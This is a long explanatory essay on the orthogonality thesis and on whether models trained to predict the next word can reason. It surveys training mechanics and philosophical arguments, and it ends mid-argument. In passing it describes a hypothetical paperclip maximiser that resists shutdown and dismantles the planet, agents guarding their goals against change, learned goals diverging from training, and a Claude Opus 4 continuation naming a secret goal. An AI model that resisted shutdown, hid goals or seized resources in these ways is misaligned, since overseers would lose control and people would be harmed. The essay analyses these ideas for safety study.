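# The orthogonality thesis and the capabilities of models trained only to predict the next word

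## Intelligence, goals and next-word prediction: the basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are developed from such networks, and many people conclude from this that they only predict the next word and so cannot really reason. People who disagree often cite the orthogonality thesis, an idea from the philosophy of artificial intelligence that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. They argue that a machine whose only goal is to predict words could therefore have any level of intelligence.

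People still raise the objection. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with "mere next-word-predicting LLMs", and then reports doubts about whether the written steps contribute much to the answers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, think the bare form of the objection commits what they call the redescription fallacy. It ignores the further training that most models receive after they have learned to predict text, and it treats the task that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes the same point by noting that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about numbers.

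None of this shows that language models reason. Millière and Buckner discuss at length the sceptical view that models mostly interpolate between familiar examples, and they grant that superficial changes to a task can make performance collapse. They conclude that researchers have to study the trained networks to find out whether they reason. The reply from orthogonality is also open to question, because it assumes that next-word prediction is a goal the machine has, and whether that is right depends on what one means by a goal.

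### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper that sets out the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom (2012) deliberately uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Someone intelligent in this sense is good at working out what will happen and how to get what they want, whether or not what they want is sensible. Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way except when they fall on a Tuesday. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but argues that the man need not be unintelligent, since he may be flawless at planning how to satisfy his odd preference.

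Bostrom's list includes prediction, so by this definition a network that predicts text very well already has some intelligence, at least with text. The dispute is over whether such a network also acquires planning and means-ends reasoning, and whether its skill extends to general reasoning. General reasoning here means answering new problems correctly across many subjects, beyond recalling or recombining familiar text.

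A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for most people, who do it to stay out of trouble. Bostrom deliberately uses strange examples of final goals for a machine: counting the grains of sand on Boracay, computing decimal places of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. A machine with a goal like these would usually have an instrumental reason to stay in existence, even if it didn't value existence for its own sake.

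Bostrom adds that, for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be part of how it makes decisions. This condition matters a great deal for language models. Under it, a goal that exists only in the engineers' plans is not yet the machine's goal.

### How a network learns to predict text

The idea of learning about language from guesses predates language models. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a game in which a player guesses a passage letter by letter and is told the right answer after each miss. In his example, the player guesses every letter of THE correctly but has to be told the first three letters of ROOM before guessing the M. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes training a language model as the same game, except that training adjusts the network after its misses.

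Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens. Words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens, three of them in *Trägheit* (inertia). The network receives the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook's toy example has a vocabulary of only four words. Given the text "So long and thanks for", the network assigns a probability of 0.44 to *all*, 0.33 to *the*, 0.15 to *your* and 0.08 to *that*.

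The training program then calculates a penalty, or log loss, of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 bit, 0.25 gives 2 bits, and 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and a probability of 1 gives no penalty. The probabilities of the wrong tokens do not appear in the formula, but they still affect the penalty, because any probability the network assigns to *your* is unavailable for *all*.

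The loss uses a logarithm because it turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so the losses on each token add up to the loss for the whole passage. Suppose a three-token phrase gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. The phrase has a probability of 0.00125 and a loss of about 9.6 bits, or 3.2 bits per token. Training is meant to lower this average. Different models split text into different tokens, so developers comparing models can divide the total loss by the amount of raw text instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives its losses in bits per byte.

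Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. A network's output depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies signals on their way from input to output. A large model such as Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. For every weight, the training program works out how a tiny change would alter the average loss on the current batch of text. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch. If the network comes to contain rules of grammar or a method for long division, they come from these small steps, not from an engineer writing them in.

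During this training, the network's guesses affect its weights but not the text. After each prediction, the program supplies the real next token instead of the network's guess, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing.

The loss cannot fall to zero, because the beginning of a sentence does not determine how it ends. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which might continue with *doctor*, *lawyer*, *reviewer* or *mother*. If those four were the only continuations and were equally common, the best possible network would give each a probability of 0.25 and have a loss of 2 bits on each prediction. This minimum is called the irreducible loss. Thrampoulidis also proves that, when a model has enough spare capacity, infinitely many settings of the weights approach the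 minimum equally well. The proofs cover a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, so they don't apply directly to a full-sized network, but they give reason for caution about inferring a network's inner workings from its loss.

### From predictions to text, and what a base model is

To generate text, a program uses the network's list of probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the context, runs the network again on the longer context, and repeats. If it picks *all* in the example above, the most probable next token is *the*, with a probability of 0.77.

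There are several ways to pick the next token. Always taking the most likely one produces the same rather dull and repetitive text every time. Drawing at random according to the probabilities soon produces an odd token, because each odd token is improbable but there are so many of them. A common compromise is to draw at a lower "temperature", which means dividing the scores by a number below one before softmax turns them into probabilities. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of *all* from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The network's weights are the same in every case, because the network supplies the probabilities and separate software picks the token.

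A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token. Millière and Buckner describe it as highly capable but hardly useful, because it continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. It can answer a question when an answer is the likely continuation. If the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", *Charles* is a probable next token, followed by *Darwin*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* how developers can get a rudimentary assistant out of a base model in this way. In one version from 2021, researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so the most plausible continuation was another helpful reply.

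Companies now train the base model further on instructions with good responses, on comparisons between better and worse responses, and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced a successful attempt. So the phrase "trained only to predict the next word" describes base models but not the assistants most people use. Still, the base stage used most of the computing in at least some recent models. It took more than 90 per cent for *Olmo 3* (2025), whose developers published their data recipe.

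### A narrow loss on broad data

Log loss is a very narrow target because it is a single number, calculated the same way for every token, whether the token appears in a recipe, a proof or a forum argument. The training text, however, is varied. Beam's developers trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which about 35 per cent came from English web pages, 35 per cent from computer code, 24 per cent from science, engineering and mathematics, and 5 per cent from web pages in other languages. Web pages make up a larger share of Olmo 3's mix, at 76 per cent.

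Predicting the next word takes different abilities in different texts, as Jurafsky and Martin show with some blanks for readers to fill in. Completing "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" with *flowers* takes some grasp of what a peony is. "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and naming who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about literature. The same network, trained with the same loss on only bus timetables, would have had no opportunity to learn any of this. A network trained on a narrow loss therefore need not have narrow abilities, though broad data does not guarantee broad ones, because the network might predict many words correctly from memorised phrases.

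Training data can also include more than what people happened to write. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose main phase of base training included about 1.57 trillion tokens of instruction-style examples, roughly 7 per cent of the pool, and some machine-written web text. A base model of this sort is still trained to predict the next token, but it has already seen many worked questions and answers, and some of its apparent talent for reasoning may come from them.

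### Three meanings of "the model's objective"

When engineers say that a base model's objective is to predict the next token, they correctly describe the training procedure. But this can be misread as a claim about the network's goals, so it helps to have separate names for the meanings of "objective."

The **training objective** is the quantity that training adjusts the network to improve, here the average log loss. It is part of the training program, and generating text does not require computing it. This is the relevant sense when people ask what a predictor could learn to do, what training has built inside it, or what the limits of prediction are. Developers change this objective when they introduce reinforcement learning.

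A **learned goal** is an aim represented inside the trained network that steers its outputs. The network may not have one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. In its example, a designer searched through possible shapes for a bottle cap that would keep water in, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A network is an optimizer in the paper's sense only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by some standard it contains.

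Even then, the standard might differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door, where every door in training is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so the system could learn either goal. The two goals would lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and a red object that is not a door. Hubinger and colleagues also draw a looser analogy to human evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people who decide not to have children. The orthogonality thesis is about agents' final goals, so it applies to learned goals rather than to the training objective. Anyone who applies it to a next-token predictor has to show that training on the loss produces such a goal, or find an argument that doesn't need one.

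A goal can also belong to a **simulated character**, a speaker or agent whose words the model produces by predicting them. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. His ambition shapes the text, but it would be odd to conclude that the network wants the job. Marks and colleagues propose that the helpful assistant a user talks to is also roughly such a character, refined by later training.

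Marks and colleagues describe a case where the distinction matters. Someone wrote the start of a passage of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model continued it by naming making paperclips as the goal. They find it extremely implausible that training gave the model this goal, and think it far more likely that the network drew on the stock character of the scheming AI in its training text, where paperclips are a familiar example. Whether a very capable predictor would want anything is therefore a question about both learned goals and characters' goals. Opinions range from the view that every goal belongs to some character to the view that the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

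## What the orthogonality thesis claims, and which versions hold up

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could outthink its makers and still not want good things, though many people assume that a machine that clever would also be wise. In the 2012 paper that introduced the thesis, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal means at right angles, so one can picture a graph with intelligence along the bottom and goals up the side. If the thesis is right, an agent could exist at nearly every point on this graph, including one with enormous intelligence and a goal that most people would find idiotic.

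Bostrom hedges the claim with "more or less" and "in principle", and gives examples of possible exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. It also takes processing power, and perhaps some intelligence, for a goal to guide an agent's decisions. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. That is a separate claim about engineering, and if it is right, some goals are likelier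 than others.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI far more intelligent than any person, whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It learns chemistry and economics because they help it make paperclips. It prevents people from switching it off because it could then make no more. When it runs out of steel it uses other materials, and it eventually takes apart the planet and everyone on it, without hating anyone or making a mistake in its reasoning.

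The story also depends on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would often want the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Orthogonality supplies only the premise that something so intelligent could care about nothing except paperclips. The story illustrates how the two theses combine, but it isn't evidence that anyone is likely to build such an agent.

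### Weak, strong and restricted versions

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any goal a capable mind could work out how to pursue, some possible agent has that goal. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be complicated, inefficient or bad at examining itself, and that its thinking needs to be only as difficult as the goal requires.

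He explains this with a story about rich aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan with a high number, while still meeting needs such as eating. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could do all this at least as well as an equally capable agent working for the money. The strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by being not intelligent enough to notice that they are pointless, because a superintelligence paid by the aliens would not have that limitation and would make more paperclips.

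The orthogonality thesis doesn't cover goals that no agent could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But Yudkowsky would count it against the thesis if agents with kinder goals could stay committed to them and build successors that shared them, while agents that wanted paperclips had special trouble doing either.

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the philosopher Armstrong grants that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent might want to be much less efficient, or to impress people who want it to be less efficient. A goal might take five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. He also drops the idea that intelligence and goals can be varied freely in the same agent. He claims only that highly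 intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He doesn't argue separately for less intelligent agents, because an agent can always be made less intelligent.

"Can exist" might mean that such an agent is possible in theory, or that people could build one. Armstrong argues for both but says he can't prove the second. His claim about machines that people could build is only that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on their final goals.

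### From "possible" to "likely"

Short restatements of the thesis tend to drop its qualifications. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) keeps one in the phrase "essentially any level of intelligence". *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps none and states that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary final goals. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes a version from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that mentions "some caveats" but describes intelligence and final goals as "independent variables".

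The orthogonality thesis is about whether intelligence and goals can occur in any combination, which is different from whether they are statistically independent. Two quantities are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other, and people often use "orthogonal" loosely to mean this. A person two metres tall can weigh 60 kilograms, but tall people are still heavier on average. Similarly, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could be possible even if nearly all the superintelligent machines that people ever built turned out to be kind, or nearly all turned out to be cruel.

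In arguments about AI, people often shift from the first meaning of the thesis to the second. When someone suggests that capable systems will probably have decent goals because their developers want them to, someone else cites the orthogonality thesis as a refutation. But the thesis rules out only the claim that capable systems are bound to have decent goals. Some people go further and reason that because only a tiny fraction of possible goals is compatible with human life, a superintelligent machine would almost certainly have a goal that isn't. This treats the machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, when in fact developers choose training data, test the results and withdraw systems that misbehave. These measures may fail, and there are serious arguments that they will, but those arguments have to be about training and testing, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

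Even careful writing about the thesis can be ambiguous. *AGI Safety Literature Review* concludes from it that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". This follows if it means only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. But it could also mean that good goals won't appear unless somebody works hard to put them there, which is a prediction that needs support beyond the thesis. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" is similarly ambiguous. He argues that high intelligence rules out very few goals, but the phrase could also mean that it makes no goal likelier than any other, which he doesn't argue. He says the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals, so they will have to work to give their systems such goals.

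### How much the variety of minds proves

The oldest argument for the thesis is that human beings are a poor guide to what minds can be like. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An evolved alien would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring, but a machine need not care about any of them.

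Yudkowsky supposes that a full description of a mind takes a million bits, which gives 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions. Each is a chance for the claim that some mind has a certain property to be true, and so for the claim that no mind has it to be false.

As he admits, this argument would work equally well for any property, which is a reason for caution. A large number of candidates doesn't help if something rules out the property in every one of them. Alan Turing proved in 1936, for example, that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running, so none of the programs a million bits long can do it. If great intelligence were incompatible with wanting paperclips for some equally fundamental reason, the number of possible minds wouldn't matter. The argument does succeed in shifting the burden of proof, because anyone who says that no intelligent mind could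 want paperclips has to explain what prevents all of them from doing so.

Humans provide more direct evidence. Armstrong notes that brilliant scientists have included the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent people bombs. He argues that if human-level AI is possible, an AI could have any goal that some human has had, because engineers could, as a last resort, copy that person's brain in software. This argument supports a wide range of goals at human-level intelligence, but leaves open whether the range changes at higher levels.

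### Beliefs, desires and moral truth

One argument against the orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent agent learns what is good, and anyone who really knows what is good will want it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the second step, because he held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could know everything about ethics and still want only to make paperclips.

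Philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, so Bostrom avoids relying on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent and never form those beliefs. Engineers might also build a system with nothing like human beliefs and desires and still be able to direct it at any goal.

Yudkowsky takes a weaker idea from Hume, that questions of fact can be separated from questions about what ought to happen. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact. A machine that computes only the answers to such questions makes no ethical judgments, so it isn't disagreeing with anyone about ethics. The thesis therefore doesn't require moral relativism. Killing people for their atoms could be objectively wrong, and the existence of a machine that did it wouldn't be evidence against that.

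Someone can therefore believe in objective moral truth and accept the thesis. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) explains that rejecting the thesis on moral grounds requires that an objective morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that the discovery compels the agent to act accordingly. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and points out that philosophers dispute every part of it. Some writers do defend views of this kind. Armstrong mentions an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, since applied to AI, that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being.

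If the Tall Order is true, even the weak form of the thesis fails, because a paperclip maximiser above a certain level of intelligence would stop pursuing paperclips. Yudkowsky accepts that the two views conflict, but he asks what the maximiser would be unable to do. It could predict exactly what people would say about right and wrong, so if somebody insists that it doesn't truly understand morality, it is hard to see what it is missing. Armstrong repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The comparison is a little unfair, since a chess computer has no information about hunger. Still, defenders of the Tall Order need to explain how a machine that started with no concern would acquire it through knowledge.

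Another objection concerns the word "intelligence". In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that to call behaviour intelligent is both to describe it and to approve of it. Every definition reflects somebody's view of what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by economically valuable work, which leaves out other kinds of work. On this view, Bostrom's thin definition of intelligence as skill at prediction and planning is not a neutral starting point.

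That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the thesis much. The values that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe belong to the people who define and test intelligence, and a system can pass a test without sharing the values of whoever wrote it. If intelligence were defined so that only agents with reasonable goals had it, the paperclip maximiser would not count as intelligent, but as Yudkowsky says, it would be no less capable.

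### Agents that accept any goal

A more direct way to show that a kind of agent is possible is to describe one. Classical decision theory does this with a formula. For each action *a* that is open to it, the agent calculates the expected utility

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*), the utility, is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The agent then takes the action with the highest total.

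Suppose an agent can either run a workshop or plant a garden. It is certain that the workshop would yield 900 paperclips and no flowers, and that the garden would yield 200 flowers and no paperclips. The agent runs the workshop if its utility function U counts paperclips and plants the garden if U counts flowers, but its predictions are the same in both cases. Its intelligence is in the probabilities and the search for good actions, and its goal is in U, so a programmer could replace U without changing anything else. As Armstrong says, the thesis is trivially true for agents of this design. He adds that neural networks and human beings aren't designed this way, and he argues about them separately.

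AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the extreme case of this approach. It receives observations and a reward signal, considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and acts to maximise its expected reward. According to Armstrong, no other agent beats it at this by more than a fixed amount, and it works with whatever reward signal its designer chooses.

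AIXI is weaker evidence for the orthogonality thesis than it looks. No computer could run it, and the versions that a computer could run in principle need infeasible amounts of computing power. AIXI can also maximize any reward signal, but that is not quite the same as pursuing any goal. Yudkowsky points out that one of the computable versions can only have goals about its own inputs, and that it would be hard to give it the goal of making diamonds exist in the outside world. If its reward came from a camera that detected diamonds, a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens would earn the same reward as real ones.

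Armstrong tries to close the gap with a thought experiment. Imagine an agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G, which sets out to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue G. If it could succeed, a real machine with goal G is possible. Someone who denies this has to say that a determined human society, given a million years, would fail to build an efficient machine with that goal, and that no reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce one. This shows how much a person has to believe to reject the thesis, but it doesn't prove the thesis, because Armstrong assumes that the designer could succeed.

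Another of his constructions starts with an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and does so accurately. He connects it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took each of several actions, then takes the one that serves G best. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence comes only with certain goals must therefore think that nobody could build such an oracle.

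### Whether an intelligent agent would keep its goal

A paperclip maximiser might be possible but not last, if a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that its goal was silly and pick a better one. The usual answer is that agents have a reason to protect their goals. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he can foresee that people would die, and he doesn't want that now. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become kind because its kinder future self would make fewer paperclips.

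The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that agents like this come from confusing two ideas of intelligence. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They say the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. They accept both premises on these readings, but the argument is then invalid because its premises use "intelligence" in two different senses.

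Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary program with superhuman instrumental intelligence whose goal is to win at Go. To be dangerous, it would need thoughts that go beyond the position on the board, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". A program that can step back from the game that far could presumably also conclude that some things matter more than winning, just as an adult playing chess with a small child can see that beating the child badly is not the point. They find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could plan to kill everyone in order to win but could not question whether it should want to win.

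Häggström agrees that a superintelligent agent could think about its final goal, and expects that it sometimes would, but he doubts that it would change that goal. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips needs a standard to choose between making them and preserving ecosystems, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, making paperclips is nearly always better. The Go program can likewise consider the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, but it will judge the statement false because only games of Go have any utility for it. So the program can have all the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list, and it rejects some of them because of its goal, not for lack of intelligence.

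This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but Häggström admits to some circularity. He assumes that an agent judges everything by its current goal, including the goal itself, and the two sides disagree partly about whether intelligent agents must do this. Humans often don't, and Häggström suggests that they change their goals because they can't see clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. A trained neural network could be in the same position.

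Powerful systems might also be able to keep some goals indefinitely but not others. Armstrong argues that superintelligent machines are very unlikely to converge on a small set of goals, partly because their designers would try to prevent it. He thinks this argument is less effective against the milder claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano assigns significant probability to a similar claim, that only some goals are stable in powerful systems of realistic size. This would be bad news because the unstable goals might include the human-friendly ones.

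### Changing goals to win trust

Bostrom himself listed several exceptions to the argument from goal stability. One is that an agent might change its goals because others can see them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) bases its whole argument on this exception.

In their basic example, an AI wants Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward if she is. Once she has been nice, the AI has no reason to give her the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she isn't nice. Suppose the AI cares only about paperclips, her help is worth 100 paperclips to it, and the reward would use up 10. If it can't make its promise believable, it gets nothing. If it visibly rewrites its goals so that breaking a promise counts as a heavy loss, Alice trusts it and it gains 90 paperclips overall. An AI that cares only about paperclips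 therefore has a good reason to make itself care about keeping promises too.

According to Miller and colleagues, an agent changes its own goal when it expects the change to serve its old goal better, when it has to care how others treat it, and when others can at least partly observe its goals. How much it changes depends on how many other agents there are and how powerful they are. An AI much more powerful than everything around it has no need to change its goal, while one with a few powerful neighbours would make some changes. Among thousands of equally matched rivals that can barely survive, all the survivors might end up with almost the same goals, and paperclips would be only a small part of them.

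Miller and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong orthogonality, but differently than Yudkowsky does. In their weak version, a goal and a level of intelligence can go together in at least one environment; in their strong version, they can go together in every environment. Their examples count only against the strong version. Against Yudkowsky's strong form, the examples are less effective than the paper's title suggests. An AI that wanted only to help people would face the same pressure from the same rivals and would have to give up some of its kindness, so an AI that wanted only to make paperclips is at no special disadvantage. The examples do show that one can't safely predict an agent's later goals from its original ones without knowing which other agents it has to deal with.

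### Minds built around one goal

In the decision-theory formula, a programmer can swap one goal for another and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. The essay *orthogonality is expensive* argues that real systems are rarely this modular because full modularity is too inefficient. A fully modular agent would have a model of the world, a planner and a reward function, each of which could be replaced separately. It would have to plan every step from scratch and store information that is useless for its present goal in case it was needed for another.

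Many systems trained by reinforcement learning use a method that takes less computation: they learn directly which actions tend to bring reward. What they learn about acting well is therefore tied to that reward, and if the reward changes, their learned behavior may be useless. Some of these systems don't learn the facts that would have mattered for other goals.

*orthogonality is expensive* separates orthogonality "in design", where engineers could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality "at runtime", where a finished AI could switch between goals as it operates, and disputes only the second. Readers replied that the thesis had always been about the first, and the author agreed that "well factoredness" might have been a better name for the topic. A specialised paperclip machine and a specialised flower machine can both exist, even if neither can do the other's job. The essay still gives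 a reason to doubt the common assumption that a system known to be capable would be just as capable with a completely different goal.

### Competition between goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible. It argues against what it calls empirical orthogonality, the idea that silly goals would still be a plausible result after a realistic history of training, self-modification and competition. The argument draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that intelligence tends towards the pursuit of more intelligence. Even if this is right, an AI devoted to its own intelligence needn't be friendly to humans.

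The argument is that a silly goal would put an AI at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a rough, everyday idea about bits of bent wire. As the AI learned more physics, it would have to keep translating that idea into new terms. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make it more capable but less devoted to its goal. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would have nothing to translate, so it would win a close race. Human history is supposed to support this, since evolution gave people a drive to explore the next valley and they ended up mapping the cosmic microwave background.

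Yudkowsky's alien story suggests the reply that a superintelligence making paperclips for money would have to do the same translating. The extra work therefore comes from the task, not from wanting paperclips for their own sake, and the strong form allows for extra work of that kind. This work could still decide which agent wins when agents with different goals compete, but the essay does not estimate how much there is, and the amount might be trivial.

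Some readers also objected that neither form of the thesis had ever been about competition. They took the strong form to be about someone who designs a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, and they thought it obvious that competition would favour some goals over others. Another reader pointed out that ants do very well without much intelligence, and suggested that software that is quick and easy to copy might favour swarms of simple agents over highly intelligent ones. For the essay itself, the crux is whether an AI with a silly goal might get far enough ahead to eliminate all competition. The essay answers that staying in control would still take a lot of thinking. That may be true, but an agent whose goal is to make paperclips could do that thinking as a means to its goal.

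*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* describes testable results that would count against its argument. One would be that increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changed. Another would be that agents with narrow, rigid targets regularly beat agents that pursued intelligence.

### Whether intelligence needs values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen goes further and denies that intelligence and values can be independent in any realistic agent. He argues that the two evolved together in living things, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Animals' senses pick out food and danger from the start, rather than first building a neutral picture of the world for the animal to compare with its preferences. When an animal tastes something bitter, for example, it both judges the thing to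 be bad and predicts that it will cause illness.

Heylighen thinks that artificial intelligence needs values for the same reason, because there is too much to consider. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible continuations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities than chess. An agent can cope only if it has some way to pick out what is relevant, and he thinks values provide it. A machine that weighed every possibility by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish. He also holds that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn to predict, so the thesis doesn't apply to them.

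No agent can consider everything, but a sense of what is relevant is different from a final goal, and certainly from decency. Chess programs play far better than any human without examining 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> games, because they recognise promising positions. "Promising" is a value of a sort, but it means only "likely to win". A paperclip maximiser would need good instincts about mines, factories and people, and all of those instincts could serve the goal of making paperclips. Heylighen's argument is stronger against an agent that calculates everything from a single formula, and real agents almost certainly don't work that way.

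Heylighen's point about language models is partly empirical. He says that a model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". This shows that the model has learned what people say about killing. The imaginary paperclip maximiser could predict that too, so the completion can't settle what the model itself would pursue, if it pursues anything. Heylighen also says that a model would never propose feeding people into a paperclip factory, except perhaps because its training text included Bostrom's example. The exception matters because models have been trained on text about that example, as Claude Opus 4's references to paperclips suggest.

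### Which version each objection touches

The weak form, that an agent with a given goal exists somewhere among possible designs, survives nearly every objection, partly because it is such a modest claim. The Moral Realism Tall Order would refute it, but only if all three of its parts are true. Heylighen's argument would also refute it if no intelligent agent could organise its instincts around a strange goal, but he gives no good reason to think so. The objection that intelligence is a thick concept affects how people word the thesis more than whether it is true.

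The strong form is more open to objection. Christiano's doubt applies to it, because goals that couldn't remain stable in a powerful system would create the kind of extra difficulty that the strong form denies. Nobody has settled whether such goals exist. The difficulty of translating "paperclip" into new physics doesn't count against the strong form, because agents that make paperclips for money face it as well as agents that want paperclips.

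Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but object to using it in an argument about general intelligence. Their objection succeeds only if an agent with general intelligence would be likely to revise its goals, which depends on how the agent works.

The remaining objections concern real systems. Miller and colleagues describe how goals might change when agents deal with one another, *orthogonality is expensive* explains why a trained system can't simply swap its goal for another, and the selection argument is about which goals would prevail in the long run. None of them shows that a paperclip maximiser is impossible. They count against the claim that goals and intelligence will be uncorrelated in the minds people build, but the arguments for the thesis never supported that claim.

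## Does the thesis imply that a next-word predictor can become a general reasoner?

People who cite the orthogonality thesis in defence of language models seldom write the argument out. Written as separate steps, it goes something like this:

1. An agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal.
2. Predicting the next word as well as possible is a final goal that an agent could have.
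3. So there could be a highly intelligent agent whose final goal is to predict the next word as well as possible.
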